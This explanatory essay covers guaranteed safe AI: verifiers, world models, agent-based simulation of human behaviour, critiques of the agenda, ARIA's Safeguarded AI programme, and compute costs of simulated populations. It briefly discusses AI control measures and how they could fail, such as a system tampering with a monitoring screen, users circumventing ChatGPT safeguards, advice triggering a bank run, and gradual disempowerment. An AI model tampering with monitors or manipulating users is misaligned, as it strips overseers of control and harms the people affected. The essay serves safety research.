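# Simulating human behaviour, economics and politics in world models for AI safety: what it costs and where agent-based modelling reaches its limits

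## What is a formal safety model of the world, and what is an agent-based model?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Before the system acts, separate software uses a mathematical model of the world to predict the effects of the system's behaviour and checks them against a formal safety standard. Agent-based modelling is an older technique, common in epidemiology and the social sciences, that simulates many individual people or firms to study the combined effects of their interactions. The two subjects meet because some effects of an AI system that works among people depend on what those people do, so the world model may need to include human behaviour, though how much is disputed.

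The term comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They criticise current practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

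### The three parts, on a hot-water tank

Suppose an AI controller runs a hot-water tank. Once a minute it reads the temperature and switches the heating element on if the water is below 55°C, and off otherwise.

The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In this example, it requires that the water never go above 60°C. The world model is a mathematical description of the effects of the controller's outputs. When the heating element is on, the water warms by at most 2°C in a minute, and when it is off, the water does not warm. The verifier is software that looks for a guarantee that the controller will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

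The proof here is short and assumes that the water starts below 57°C. If the water is at 55°C or more, the element is off and the temperature cannot rise. If it is below 55°C, it gains at most 2 degrees in the next minute, so it ends that minute below 57°C. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the water never reaches 60°C. A test would have covered only the days on which it was run. The proof also doesn't depend on how the controller got its rule, so the same guarantee would hold for a neural network that nobody can interpret, provided the verifier could establish that the network switches the element in this way.

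Some guarantees need no world model. "The controller never switches the element on at a reading of 55°C or higher" is about inputs and outputs, so a verifier can check it by examining the controller alone. "The water never goes above 60°C" is about an outcome, which also depends on the power of the element and the size of the tank. If the same controller is wired to a small tank that gains 6 degrees a minute, water at 54.9°C goes to 60.9°C and may scald somebody, even though the controller has behaved exactly as before. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between these input-output and input-outcome relations, and most of what people mean by harm concerns outcomes.

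A specification need not capture everything that people value. In their 2023 explanation of an early version of the agenda, Kolly and Segerie repeat an example from Dalrymple: one can be confident that a listener's hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, without understanding music. The hope is that similarly cautious limits exist for larger dangers. "Harm" in general is much harder to specify, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition only as a starting point.

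### Probability, nondeterminism and sound overapproximation

The proof relied heavily on the phrase "at most 2 degrees", which gives neither an exact figure nor a probability. Models can be inexact in different ways, and a temperature bound is enough to show the differences.

Probability assigns a number to each possibility, as in "there is a 1% chance that the water will pass 50°C today". Nondeterminism allows a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, as in "the water will be below 50°C". A sound overapproximation is a model whose set of possible outcomes includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. If the real water always stays between 40°C and 48°C, then "below 50°C" is a sound overapproximation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the agenda, uses a bound of 50 in the same way to argue that a claim about the world can be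 accurate without being exact.

A model that is too narrow has very different consequences from one that is too generous. If the real water can reach 52°C, the bound "below 50°C" is unsound, and a proof that relies on it may fail in the real tank. A model that is too generous is safe but can be useless. If the tank model had allowed a rise of up to 10 degrees a minute, no verifier could have verified the controller, even though it is harmless.

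Dalrymple and colleagues combine both kinds of uncertainty in their formal definition. They write a world model as a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions open to the AI system and O the set of observations it can receive. The symbol Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets. Given a state and an action, then, the model returns a *set of probability distributions* over what the system will observe next and what state the world will be in. For the tank, an engineer might put the chance of a stuck switch somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and decline to be more precise. Every distribution in that range belongs to the set. The literature calls uncertainty with definite odds Bayesian, and uncertainty without them Knightian.

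The specification then gives each pairing of a controller and a world model a value between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The result may be an absolute proof or a sound bound, such as a guarantee of at most a 1% chance that some component exceeds 15°C while it operates. A weaker result is an estimate that is guaranteed to converge to the right value as the computation runs longer, but with no guarantee of how close it is at any given point.

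These guarantees are relative to the model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the chance of error is at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tank takes 1,440 one-minute steps in a day. With an error chance of one in a thousand per step, the lower bound for the day is only about 24%; with one in a million, it is about 99.9%. This is one reason the proposals add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and hands control to a simpler backup when they differ. Another remedy is to ask for guarantees over short periods and renew them.

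### Six levels of world model

World models differ in how much trust they deserve. Dalrymple and colleagues set out six levels, ordered by how much safety each would give if somebody managed to build it:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and in the way the developers built the system.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator, which predicts but which nobody can inspect.
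- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, which human experts in the field have audited in full.
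- Level 4: the world model describes real phenomena and carries a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Neither end of the scale uses a world model, but for opposite reasons. The tank controller's rule never to heat at a reading of 55°C or more could qualify for Level 5 because it holds whatever the outside world is like, but few interesting statements about outcomes could qualify.

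It is less clear where simulations of people belong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention epidemic simulators among the models that scientists already build by hand, and say this manual approach would yield Level 4 or 5. By their own definitions, that looks too high for an epidemic simulator, since nobody has derived one from physics. Level 3, where experts audit the causal assumptions, seems the highest level it could reach. They allow a single system to mix levels, with strong models of its engineered parts and weaker ones of its interactions with society. They also doubt that engineers could write a sufficiently accurate model of something like the world economy entirely by hand.

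### Where the proposal came from

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 forerunner by David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad), proposed separating three jobs that a single trained system usually does together. One part would learn a model of the world and collect people's preferences, another would plan using that model, and a third would act in real time. Kolly and Segerie liken the world model to a cross between Google Earth and two video games. They expect it to be among the most ambitious scientific projects ever attempted, although they report that Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They also say it is unresolved how much of human civilisation the model would have to simulate.

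Dalrymple has since described that draft as largely outdated. The work moved to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where its aims also changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that commercial AI models were improving so fast that the programme stopped selecting a team to build specialised ones and focused instead on a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the resulting plan, which starts with cybersecurity. It includes epidemiology and macroeconomic modelling as a further frontier, where Ammann suggests that verification may have to check for consistency rather than correctness. That would be a considerably weaker guarantee than in the hot-water tank example, because a consistent model can still be wrong.

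### Agent-based models

Agent-based models have a long record in those two fields, among others. Bonabeau (2002), in *Agent-based modeling*, presented the method as a way to simulate human systems, including flows, organisations and markets. Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, define it as representing the behaviour of individuals to study social phenomena.

According to Macal (2018), a typical agent-based model contains agents with attributes and behaviours, a structure that determines who interacts with whom and how, and an environment. Macal adds that researchers have no agreed definition of "agent". *An Early Stage Researcher's Primer on Systems Medicine Terminology* uses the word for simple particles, white blood cells and software that learns. All of these have an internal state and rules for dealing with other agents. The models below use rule-based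 agents, whose choices come from a short formula or program.

A model with six people, Ana, Ben, Cal, Dia, Eli and Fay, is small enough to run by hand. Each person is susceptible, infectious or recovered. Ben knows Ana, Cal and Dia. Dia also knows Eli, and Eli knows Fay. In each one-day step, every infectious person meets all their contacts, and the modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each contact who is still susceptible. If the number is below 0.5, the contact catches the disease and is infectious the next day. People who were infectious that day recover overnight and cannot catch it again.

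Ana starts out infectious. Three steps then go like this:

| Day | Infectious | Susceptible contact | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | 0.31 | Ben catches it |
| 2 | Ben | Cal | 0.72 | Cal escapes |
| 2 | Ben | Dia | 0.18 | Dia catches it |
| 3 | Dia | Eli | 0.64 | Eli escapes |

After the third day nobody is infectious, so the outbreak ends with three cases. If the first number had been 0.83, Ben would have escaped and the outbreak would have ended with Ana. Modellers can learn little from a single run, so they collect an ensemble, which is many runs with different random numbers or parameters. This model is simple enough to calculate the results of a large ensemble exactly: half of all runs end with one case, one run in 32 reaches all six people, and the average is about 2.2 cases.

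Larger models work the same way, with more people and longer rules. Some jump from one event to the next instead of using a fixed time step. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* describes both this approach and models that advance day by day.

### The same outbreak as an equation

The traditional alternative tracks totals instead of individuals. Let S be the number of susceptible people and I the number infectious. On average, a person in the small network knows a third of the other five, and half of the meetings between a susceptible and an infectious person pass on the disease, so the expected number of new cases each day is S × I × ⅓ × ½, or S × I ÷ 6. Starting from S = 5 and I = 1, this gives 0.83 new cases on the first day, 0.58 on the second and 0.35 on the third, and about 3.1 people have had the disease by the end.

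The equation takes a few seconds with a calculator and needs no random numbers, but it gives 3.1 cases whoever falls ill first. In the agent-based version, the average is 2.9 cases if the outbreak starts with Ben, who has three contacts, and 2.0 if it starts with Fay, who has one. An equation for totals is much more accurate for a large population whose members mix freely than for a group of six people.

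Modellers turn to agents when the population is not like that. People differ in their attributes and in whom they know, and an average over Ben and Fay describes neither of them. People also adapt. Suppose that Dia hears Ben is ill and stays at home. In the run above, she would then never meet him, the draw of 0.18 would not take place, and the outbreak would stop at two cases. An agent-based modeller can add this behaviour as one more line in Dia's rule. Anyone working with totals has to guess how such decisions will change the whole curve, and the guess may be wrong once what people know or fear changes. *Systems modeling and simulation applications for critical care medicine* compares the older approach to describing a forest as one indivisible thing, and agent-based modelling to describing the trees and letting the forest emerge.

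The modeller still has to choose a rule for Dia, and a formal safety model cannot simply assume that the choice is right. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which gives each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier then has to check the specification against every one of them.

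In the six-person outbreak, suppose Dia can either see her contacts as usual or stay at home, and the model assigns no probability to either choice. The chance that all six people catch the disease is 1 in 32 if she sees her contacts and zero if she stays at home. The chance is therefore at most 1 in 32 whichever she does, so the bound requires no prediction of her behaviour. But it is sound only if those two options cover everything the real Dia might do. If she also visits Fay, whom she never meets in the model, the chance rises to 1 in 16.

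## Does a safety model need to include society?

In 2023, a reader commenting on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of Dalrymple's plan asked whether simulating sciences such as chemistry and biology would be enough, or whether the model would also need to include human behaviour, economics and politics. The reader expected that it would, and worried that simulating hundreds of millions of intelligent agents might take too many resources to be possible.

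One of the authors replied with a guess at Dalrymple's view, warning that it was very simplified and probably wrong. On this account, the AI system only has to be harmless locally and for a short time. It must not attack people with weapons, remove oxygen from the air or raise radiation levels. These are physical dangers, so the model needs detailed physics and chemistry but can treat economics and politics coarsely, and nobody should simulate millions of people.

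The argument depends on a mathematical account of the human boundaries the system must respect, a time limit on the system's actions, and a review in which stakeholders judge the results.

### Boundaries, time limits and review

Dalrymple proposes defining human boundaries with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, observing the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. For a person, it is roughly the skin and the senses. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple accepts that under this definition the specification could cover deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside, but probably not deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the blanket and preventing it would mean crossing the boundary.

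A designer can set such a boundary for a gas leak without any social theory. A pandemic is less simple, because the number of people who fall ill depends on who meets whom, as in the six-person outbreak. But a designer can avoid the need for an epidemic model by forbidding the system to release any pathogen. The 2023 reply seems right wherever a designer can set the limit on a physical precondition instead of a social outcome.

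There are fewer such swaps for words and money. Everything a person reads or hears enters through the senses, so counting all persuasion as crossing the boundary would stop the system from talking to anyone, while counting none of it would allow the system to persuade people to give up their savings. A rule between those extremes requires some account of how people respond to what they hear. Dalrymple's plan would soon need such an account, because it aims at a "pivotal process", an intervention large enough to end the period of acute danger from AI, and one of the two examples that Kolly and Segerie give is a very persuasive chatbot.

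To enforce the time limit, designers would train each system with a reward that turns negative if the system has not shut down by a deadline, perhaps a minute for a system with one narrow task and a week for the system that directs the others. If the training works, the system has no reason to keep acting after the deadline. Its effects can last much longer, since a contract it signs in a minute may run for thirty years. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues calls for a model of all future effects that matter to the specification, so the model would also have to cover those that continue after the system shuts down.

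Answers that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose an AI adviser tells a bank's customers that they would be slightly safer if they moved £5,000 elsewhere. The bank has £10 billion in deposits and £1 billion in cash. A single withdrawal is 0.00005% of the deposits, so a verifier that examines one answer at a time finds nothing wrong. If 300,000 customers follow the advice in the same week, they ask for £1.5 billion and the bank cannot pay, even though the adviser has crossed nobody's boundary and has shut down on time. To detect the danger, the verifier needs a model that includes the other customers and the bank's cash. An upper limit on the number of people who might follow the advice would do, so the model does not need to simulate 300,000 minds. A coarse economic model can therefore be enough, but only if the modeller includes the right variables.

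That leaves the review described in the 2023 reply, in which stakeholders look at what the system has done and, if they dislike it, train another one or improve the model. This works when people can see the harm quickly and undo it, which is not the case with a bank failure. Another problem arises before the system runs, when software in the full plan calculates how well each stakeholder would do under several candidate policies and then looks for a fair bargain. Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be, how much weight each would get, and how anyone would evaluate their gains and losses in each scenario. The gains and losses of a country or a company are largely economic and political, so the bargaining step needs the kind of forecast that the boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

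The reply was also sceptical of it, and said this would probably not change until somebody produced the mathematical model of human boundaries or a very persuasive prototype.

### Harm too slow for a weekly check

Some social harms might never trigger a review. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. That dependence weakens as AI systems take over the work.

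Their account of the economy shows the mechanism most clearly. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. People earn wages by producing things and spend them on what they want, which steers production toward human wants. If AI replaces human labour, wages shrink and people have less influence over what is produced. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to shape policy and public opinion in favour of automation.

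The outcome might be relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control less and less of the economy. It might also be absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this could end in human extinction, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

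A time-limited guarantee might miss such a process. Suppose a specification lets the share of spending decisions that people make fall by at most 1% of its current level each week. Every weekly check can pass for five years while that share falls to about 7% of its starting level (0.99²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.07). A specification with a fixed minimum share would catch the decline, but the model would then have to include employment, taxes and ownership and track them for years. It would also have to cover AI systems that other companies run, which a verifier attached to one system does not control.

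How much weight the scenario deserves is uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that the labour share of US income has stayed near 60% through more than a century of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such accounts share. Kulveit and colleagues offer a chain of plausible mechanisms rather than a forecast, and a verifier could not use it until someone turned those mechanisms into equations or rules.

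### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

Whether anyone could build a good enough model is a separate question. Kolly and Segerie call the optimistic answer the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that people can make a simulation precise enough that a system which behaves properly in it will also behave properly in the real world, and cheap enough for developers to train an AI system inside it. Since the plan uses many world models at once, "precise enough" means that the collection is large enough for reality to be close to some of them.

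The hypothesis does not require a complete science. A system that has passed its checks should be too cautious to interfere with experiments at CERN, so the modellers can start at quantum chemistry without a unified theory of physics. But they cannot simulate even one room molecule by molecule, so the model would have to switch scales, including detailed chemistry when a robot is mixing reagents and leaving it out when the robot is moving chairs.

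Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the hypothesis in the comments, especially its claim about computation. He found it very implausible that a sufficiently good simulation would be as easy to make as the Large Hadron Collider, which was Dalrymple's comparison. For example, he doubted that anyone could use this method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, and he thought an AI system would have to do something like this to be useful.

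Greenblatt also endorsed another commenter's objection about a screen that shows which program is running on a computer. To guarantee that an AI system cannot tamper with the screen, the model has to rule out attacks through undiscovered security flaws. The developers might then have to verify all of the computer's hardware and software, which could use up the budget before they had modelled anything else. A cautious model that rejects any action not shown to be harmless might avoid this problem, but it would also reject many useful actions.

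Neither Dalrymple's comparison nor Greenblatt's doubt included a calculation. Greenblatt proposed small prototypes to test the main points of disagreement early, and expected them to fail. His examples, a factory and a screen, include no crowds or markets. Simulating a population would require computation beyond what those examples need.

### How well social theory predicts

In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues give society a larger role than the 2023 reply did. They expect that the world model will often have to cover human behaviour, though less rigorously than machinery, with the amount of detail depending on the specification and the setting. Their example of a self-driving car includes models of other road users and of people's preferences. They also mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. A million miles of safe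 driving would then no longer be good evidence about the next million, even though the car's software had not changed.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include estimates of its own uncertainty, and every other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, which are usually unstated. They also argue that an AI system can only be seriously dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans. If it can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible.

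This last argument has three weaknesses. A dangerous system only has to predict the results of the plan it has chosen, while a verifier has to establish bounds on the results of everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also sit in a neural network that nobody can inspect. Finally, a system can cause social harm without planning or predicting it, as the adviser in the banking example did when it caused a bank run.

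Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that social and mental models are necessary. In his account, engineers trust a device when they have a manageable theory of it and have tested that theory. The safety case for a steam locomotive can ignore streets, fields and beaches because the locomotive stays on its rails. Nobody has such a theory of a large neural network, so Worden wants an outer control system, with a theory that engineers can understand, to veto dangerous outputs. A control system that can forecast only physical effects will miss the many dangers that depend on how people behave.

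Worden thinks the necessary theories are hard to find because theories of history, psychology and economics typically have none of three strengths found in good physical theories. Physicists know fairly exactly where a theory applies. Newton's mechanics, for instance, works at speeds far below that of light. A good physical theory also accounts for a great deal of data with a few assumptions, and it usually gives predictions with a margin of error. He therefore considers modelling the social world a daunting research challenge that requires advances in science.

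If both conclusions are right, a safe system needs a social model that nobody can make trustworthy, so nobody can yet make a safe system of the kind Worden wants. His comparison is also very general, and he does not examine any particular model of an epidemic or a market. Some parts of a social model may be easier to build than others. A bank's cash reserve, for example, is easier to describe than its customers' fears, and a verifier may be able to use a description of the reserve without a theory of those fears.

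Worden sees some hope in using probabilities, particularly in Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Scientist AI would form theories about the world but not act in it. As Worden describes it, the system would keep many theories at once, give each a probability based on the evidence, and use them to estimate the risk of an action that another AI system proposes. Bengio and colleagues do not define how much of the world the model should cover, but Worden believes they mean to include society.

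Suppose that such a system has three theories about whether a piece of financial advice will start a bank run:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of a bank run if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Customers mostly ignore advice | 60% | 0.1% |
| Some customers follow it | 30% | 1% |
| Customers copy one another | 10% | 20% |

The overall risk is 0.06% + 0.3% + 2%, or about 2.4%. If the limit is 1%, the system blocks the advice, even though there is a 90% chance that the true risk is within the limit. So weak social theory doesn't necessarily make the system unsafe, but it can make it very restrictive, which Worden accepts. The method has a more serious weakness if the third theory is missing from the list. The other two, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%, then give a risk of 0.4%, and the system allows the advice.

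### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Some critics think that guaranteed safe AI requires too much of models even where no people are involved. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because developers then have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification as one method among several, but he would prefer safety researchers to spend their time listing specific threats and asking directly why each would or would not be a problem.

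In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson expects proofs about AI systems to cover simplified descriptions of the world and to hold for short periods at best. Engineers proved that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander would run as designed, for example, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson also points out that a proof requires detailed data about the initial state of the world. He thinks nobody should expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform.

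Nora Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Much of the answer relies on sound overapproximation, because a model used only to show that a quantity stays below some limit does not need exact starting data. A model can also leave out most of the underlying detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented this contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to win matches against people. The spring model has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a simple model can work well but does not provide a guarantee.

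The sharpest disagreement is about DNA. Other researchers had proposed requiring proof that everything a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans, and Hatfield-Dodds said that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a narrower check would do. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a modeller can check whether any pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. This check would also forbid some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond present capabilities, so Hatfield-Dodds is right about the current state of the science, but the narrower check gives researchers a definite problem to work on.

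Nobody has found a comparable checkpoint for social harm, and Ammann concedes a good deal to the critics on this point in replying to them. Ammann describes guaranteed safe AI as best suited to fields with solid scientific understanding and no chaotic behaviour. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out, and Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates. Ammann, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, does not present the approach as a solution to every risk from AI.

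However, restricting the approach to suitable fields leaves the others unprotected. Hatfield-Dodds expects that machine learning will keep outperforming verified software at many tasks and that people will use it for them. Chatbots, which Ammann sets aside, are already in use, and some of AI's most direct effects on society come through them.

### Three systems compared

A modeller can work out how much of society to include by checking what each term in the safety specification depends on. The table does this for three systems, using simplified specifications. For the drug-design system, it also shows what happens as the specification widens.

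| System | Safety specification | Social variables in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Power-grid controller | Frequency and voltage stay within set limits | Total demand, and how customers respond to prices and events |
| Drug-design system | No proposed molecule is more toxic than a set limit | None |
| Drug-design system, wider specification | No patient suffers serious harm from a proposed drug | Also who takes the drug, at what dose and with which other medicines |
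| Adviser with millions of users | No advice leads to serious harm | Who follows the advice, what they believe, how other people react, and what banks, hospitals and other institutions can cope with |

The grid controller serves millions of people, but it can model most of them by their total demand. Take a million homes, each with a 1% chance of running a 3-kilowatt kettle at any moment. Average demand from the kettles is 30 megawatts, and if the households act independently, it usually stays within about 0.3 megawatts of that. This is the averaging that Ammann has in mind. It fails when people act together. If a football match ends and a fifth of the homes put the kettle on, demand jumps to 600 megawatts. The modeller could assume that every kettle might run at once, which gives a limit of 3,000 megawatts. That limit is sound, but the operator would have to hold power in reserve for an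 event that will almost certainly never happen. A limit based on past matches would require less reserve, but a future match could exceed it.

The drug-design system needs no social variables as long as its specification covers only the molecule. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such a limit on how harmful the molecules from automated medical research may be. They note that physics alone would not settle whether a molecule meets the limit, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. If the specification covers patients, the model has to include social behaviour, because many people take more than the prescribed dose or combine drugs that are safe separately. If it also rules out poisonings, the model needs to represent who could make the substance and who might want to. The developers could keep the narrow specification and leave the rest to doctors and regulators, but then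 the guarantee would not cover patients.

Nearly every term in the adviser's specification depends on other people. Whether a sentence is harmful may depend on who reads it and what thousands of other users are reading that day. Worden adds that people tend to assume anything that can hold a conversation has beliefs and feelings. A model of the adviser's effects would therefore also have to predict what users come to think of the adviser itself. Dalrymple and colleagues consider avoiding these problems by requiring only that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful. The model would then not need to include society, but the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, and the bank run would still happen if the adviser did not foresee it.

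The number of people a system affects is therefore a poor guide to the size of the social model it needs. The grid controller and the adviser might serve the same households, but the adviser needs a far larger model because its specification, unlike most of the grid controller's, depends on what particular people decide.

### What ARIA chose to work on

The main public programme in this field has so far kept to problems that involve few people. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI in 2025, shortly before applications were due to close. Dalrymple, who was then running the programme, told ARIA's interviewer that he would more likely than not have selected no team. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof.

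The rapid progress of commercial AI models was only one reason the programme changed direction. The original plan was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. By May 2026 Ammann, now the programme director, thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

The new plan starts with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. He explained that results arrive faster in information technology than elsewhere. There was also a precedent in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, where verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. A firewall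 also suits the method because its specification can define which data may pass, and the verifier can check that without knowing who sent the data or why.

Ammann's thesis lists epidemiology and macroeconomics under scientific modelling, as a later frontier. The aim there is to make complicated models easier to audit and combine, rather than to certify an AI system that acts on its own. Ammann writes that the target may have to shift from correctness to consistency because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. Suppose an epidemic model has 30% of workers staying at home during an outbreak, while the economic model connected to it has all of them at work. A consistency check would find this contradiction, but it would miss the error if both models had 30% and the real figure turned out to be 60%.

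The thesis covers the worry about disempowerment separately, in a strand of work on whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people now keep them in line with human interests. Ammann treats this as a problem for social science and institutional design, and does not propose to settle it with a proof. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann expects others to build its most important applications after that.

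## How much computation does a simulated population need?

Simulating a large population takes little computation if each person follows a short formula, but an extremely large amount if each person is a prompted language model. For 300 million people who each make one decision an hour, using language models takes about 20 billion times as much arithmetic as using formulas.

### The cost formula

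Let C be the total number of operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Then

C = P × R × T × N × (d + k × i).

N is the number of agents and T is the number of time steps. In each step, every agent makes a decision, which takes d operations, and interacts with k contacts, using i operations for each. R is the number of runs in the ensemble. P is the number of parameter settings the modeller tries, such as different values for how infectious a virus is.

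The six-person outbreak runs its course in at most five days. A modeller who simulates it 1,000 times for each of 20 infection probabilities has to compute 20 × 1,000 × 5 × 6 = 600,000 person-days. A laptop can do that in about a second.

Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, describes one step of an agent's life in similar terms:

sᵢ(t+1) = f( sᵢ(t), ⊕ mᵢⱼ(t), ℓ(·|sᵢ(t)), e(t; θ) ).

The new state of agent i depends on its old state sᵢ, the messages mᵢⱼ from its neighbours (combined by ⊕), its behaviour ℓ, and the environment e with parameters θ. In the cost formula, k × i covers combining the messages and d covers the behaviour. A modeller can write ℓ as one line of code or use a language model for it without changing the rest of the equation.

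### Pairs and links

If every agent can affect every other agent directly, the computer has to process N(N − 1)/2 pairs in each step. Six people make 15 pairs and 60 people make 1,770, so a population ten times larger needs over a hundred times as much computation. Modellers avoid this by giving each agent a list of contacts. If a network of six people has 5 links, a network of 60 with the same average number of contacts has 50, so the computation grows only in proportion to the population.

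Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, use contact lists in a COVID-19 model of New York City with 8.4 million agents. In each step, the probability that person i catches the disease is

pᵢ = 1 − exp( −(β Sᵢ / nᵢ) × Σ Iⱼ ),

where nᵢ is the number of contacts, Sᵢ the person's susceptibility and β the effective contact rate. The sum counts the contacts who are infectious. Take somebody with four contacts, one of them infectious, and let S be 1 and β be 0.8. The probability is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, and to find it the computer looks up four people instead of 8.4 million.

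A population of 300 million agents has 4.5 × 10¹⁶ pairs. If each agent has 20 contacts, the population has 3 billion links, 15 million times fewer. In some models, all agents respond to one shared number, such as a market price, instead of to each other. The computer then calculates that number once, and every agent reads it.

Giving agents fewer contacts saves more computation, but it can change the result. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 language-model agents exchanging opinions for 20 days. Opinions were assigned at random, which should make about 40% of the agents sceptics at the start. On networks with an average of six contacts or fewer, 35% to 39% were sceptics at the end. On networks with about 54 contacts, including one taken from real friendships on the streaming site Twitch, 49% to 64% were. Cutting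 the links by a factor of nine would therefore have hidden most of the change.

### A year in the life of 300 million rule-based agents

If 300 million agents, somewhat fewer than the population of the United States, each make one decision an hour for a year (8,760 hours), they make about 2.6 trillion decisions. If each decision and its interactions take 1,000 operations, one run takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations.

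That is a small job for modern hardware. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics processor introduced in 2020, can do about 2 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second at its peak. At that rate, it would simulate the year in a little over two minutes and complete 1,000 runs in about a day and a half.

Real simulations run well below peak speed, often because the processor is waiting for data. Each agent in the example looks up 20 contacts an hour, which adds up to 5 × 10¹³ lookups a year across all agents. An ordinary processor core may wait 100 nanoseconds for each lookup if the contacts are scattered through memory. One core would then spend about 60 days waiting and, at ten billion operations a second, only three days on the arithmetic. Graphics processors reduce the total wait by keeping thousands of lookups in progress at once.

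The population also has to fit in memory. At 100 bytes for each agent's state and 80 for the contact list, the example needs 54 gigabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte A100. A complete table of who knows whom would need 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to fit in memory. Guan and colleagues store only the links that exist in their billion-agent network, in a standard compressed format.

A larger model has to be split among several machines, which then have to exchange data about their agents. Suppose 100 servers hold 3 million agents each and can do 10¹² operations a second. They finish the arithmetic for the whole year in 26 seconds. If contacts are spread at random, 99% of them are on another server. With 8 bytes per message and connections of 100 gigabits a second, exchanging the messages takes over five minutes. The modeller can cut this to about 17 seconds by keeping households and neighbourhoods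 together, so that only 5% of contacts are on another server. But the servers must still wait for the slowest one at the end of every simulated hour, because no agent's next decision can start until that hour is complete.

### The same year with language models

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model does about two operations per active parameter, which is an adjustable number it uses for that token. If a model has 10 billion active parameters and uses 1,000 tokens per decision, each decision takes 2 × 10¹³ operations. The 2.6 trillion decisions in the simulated year take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

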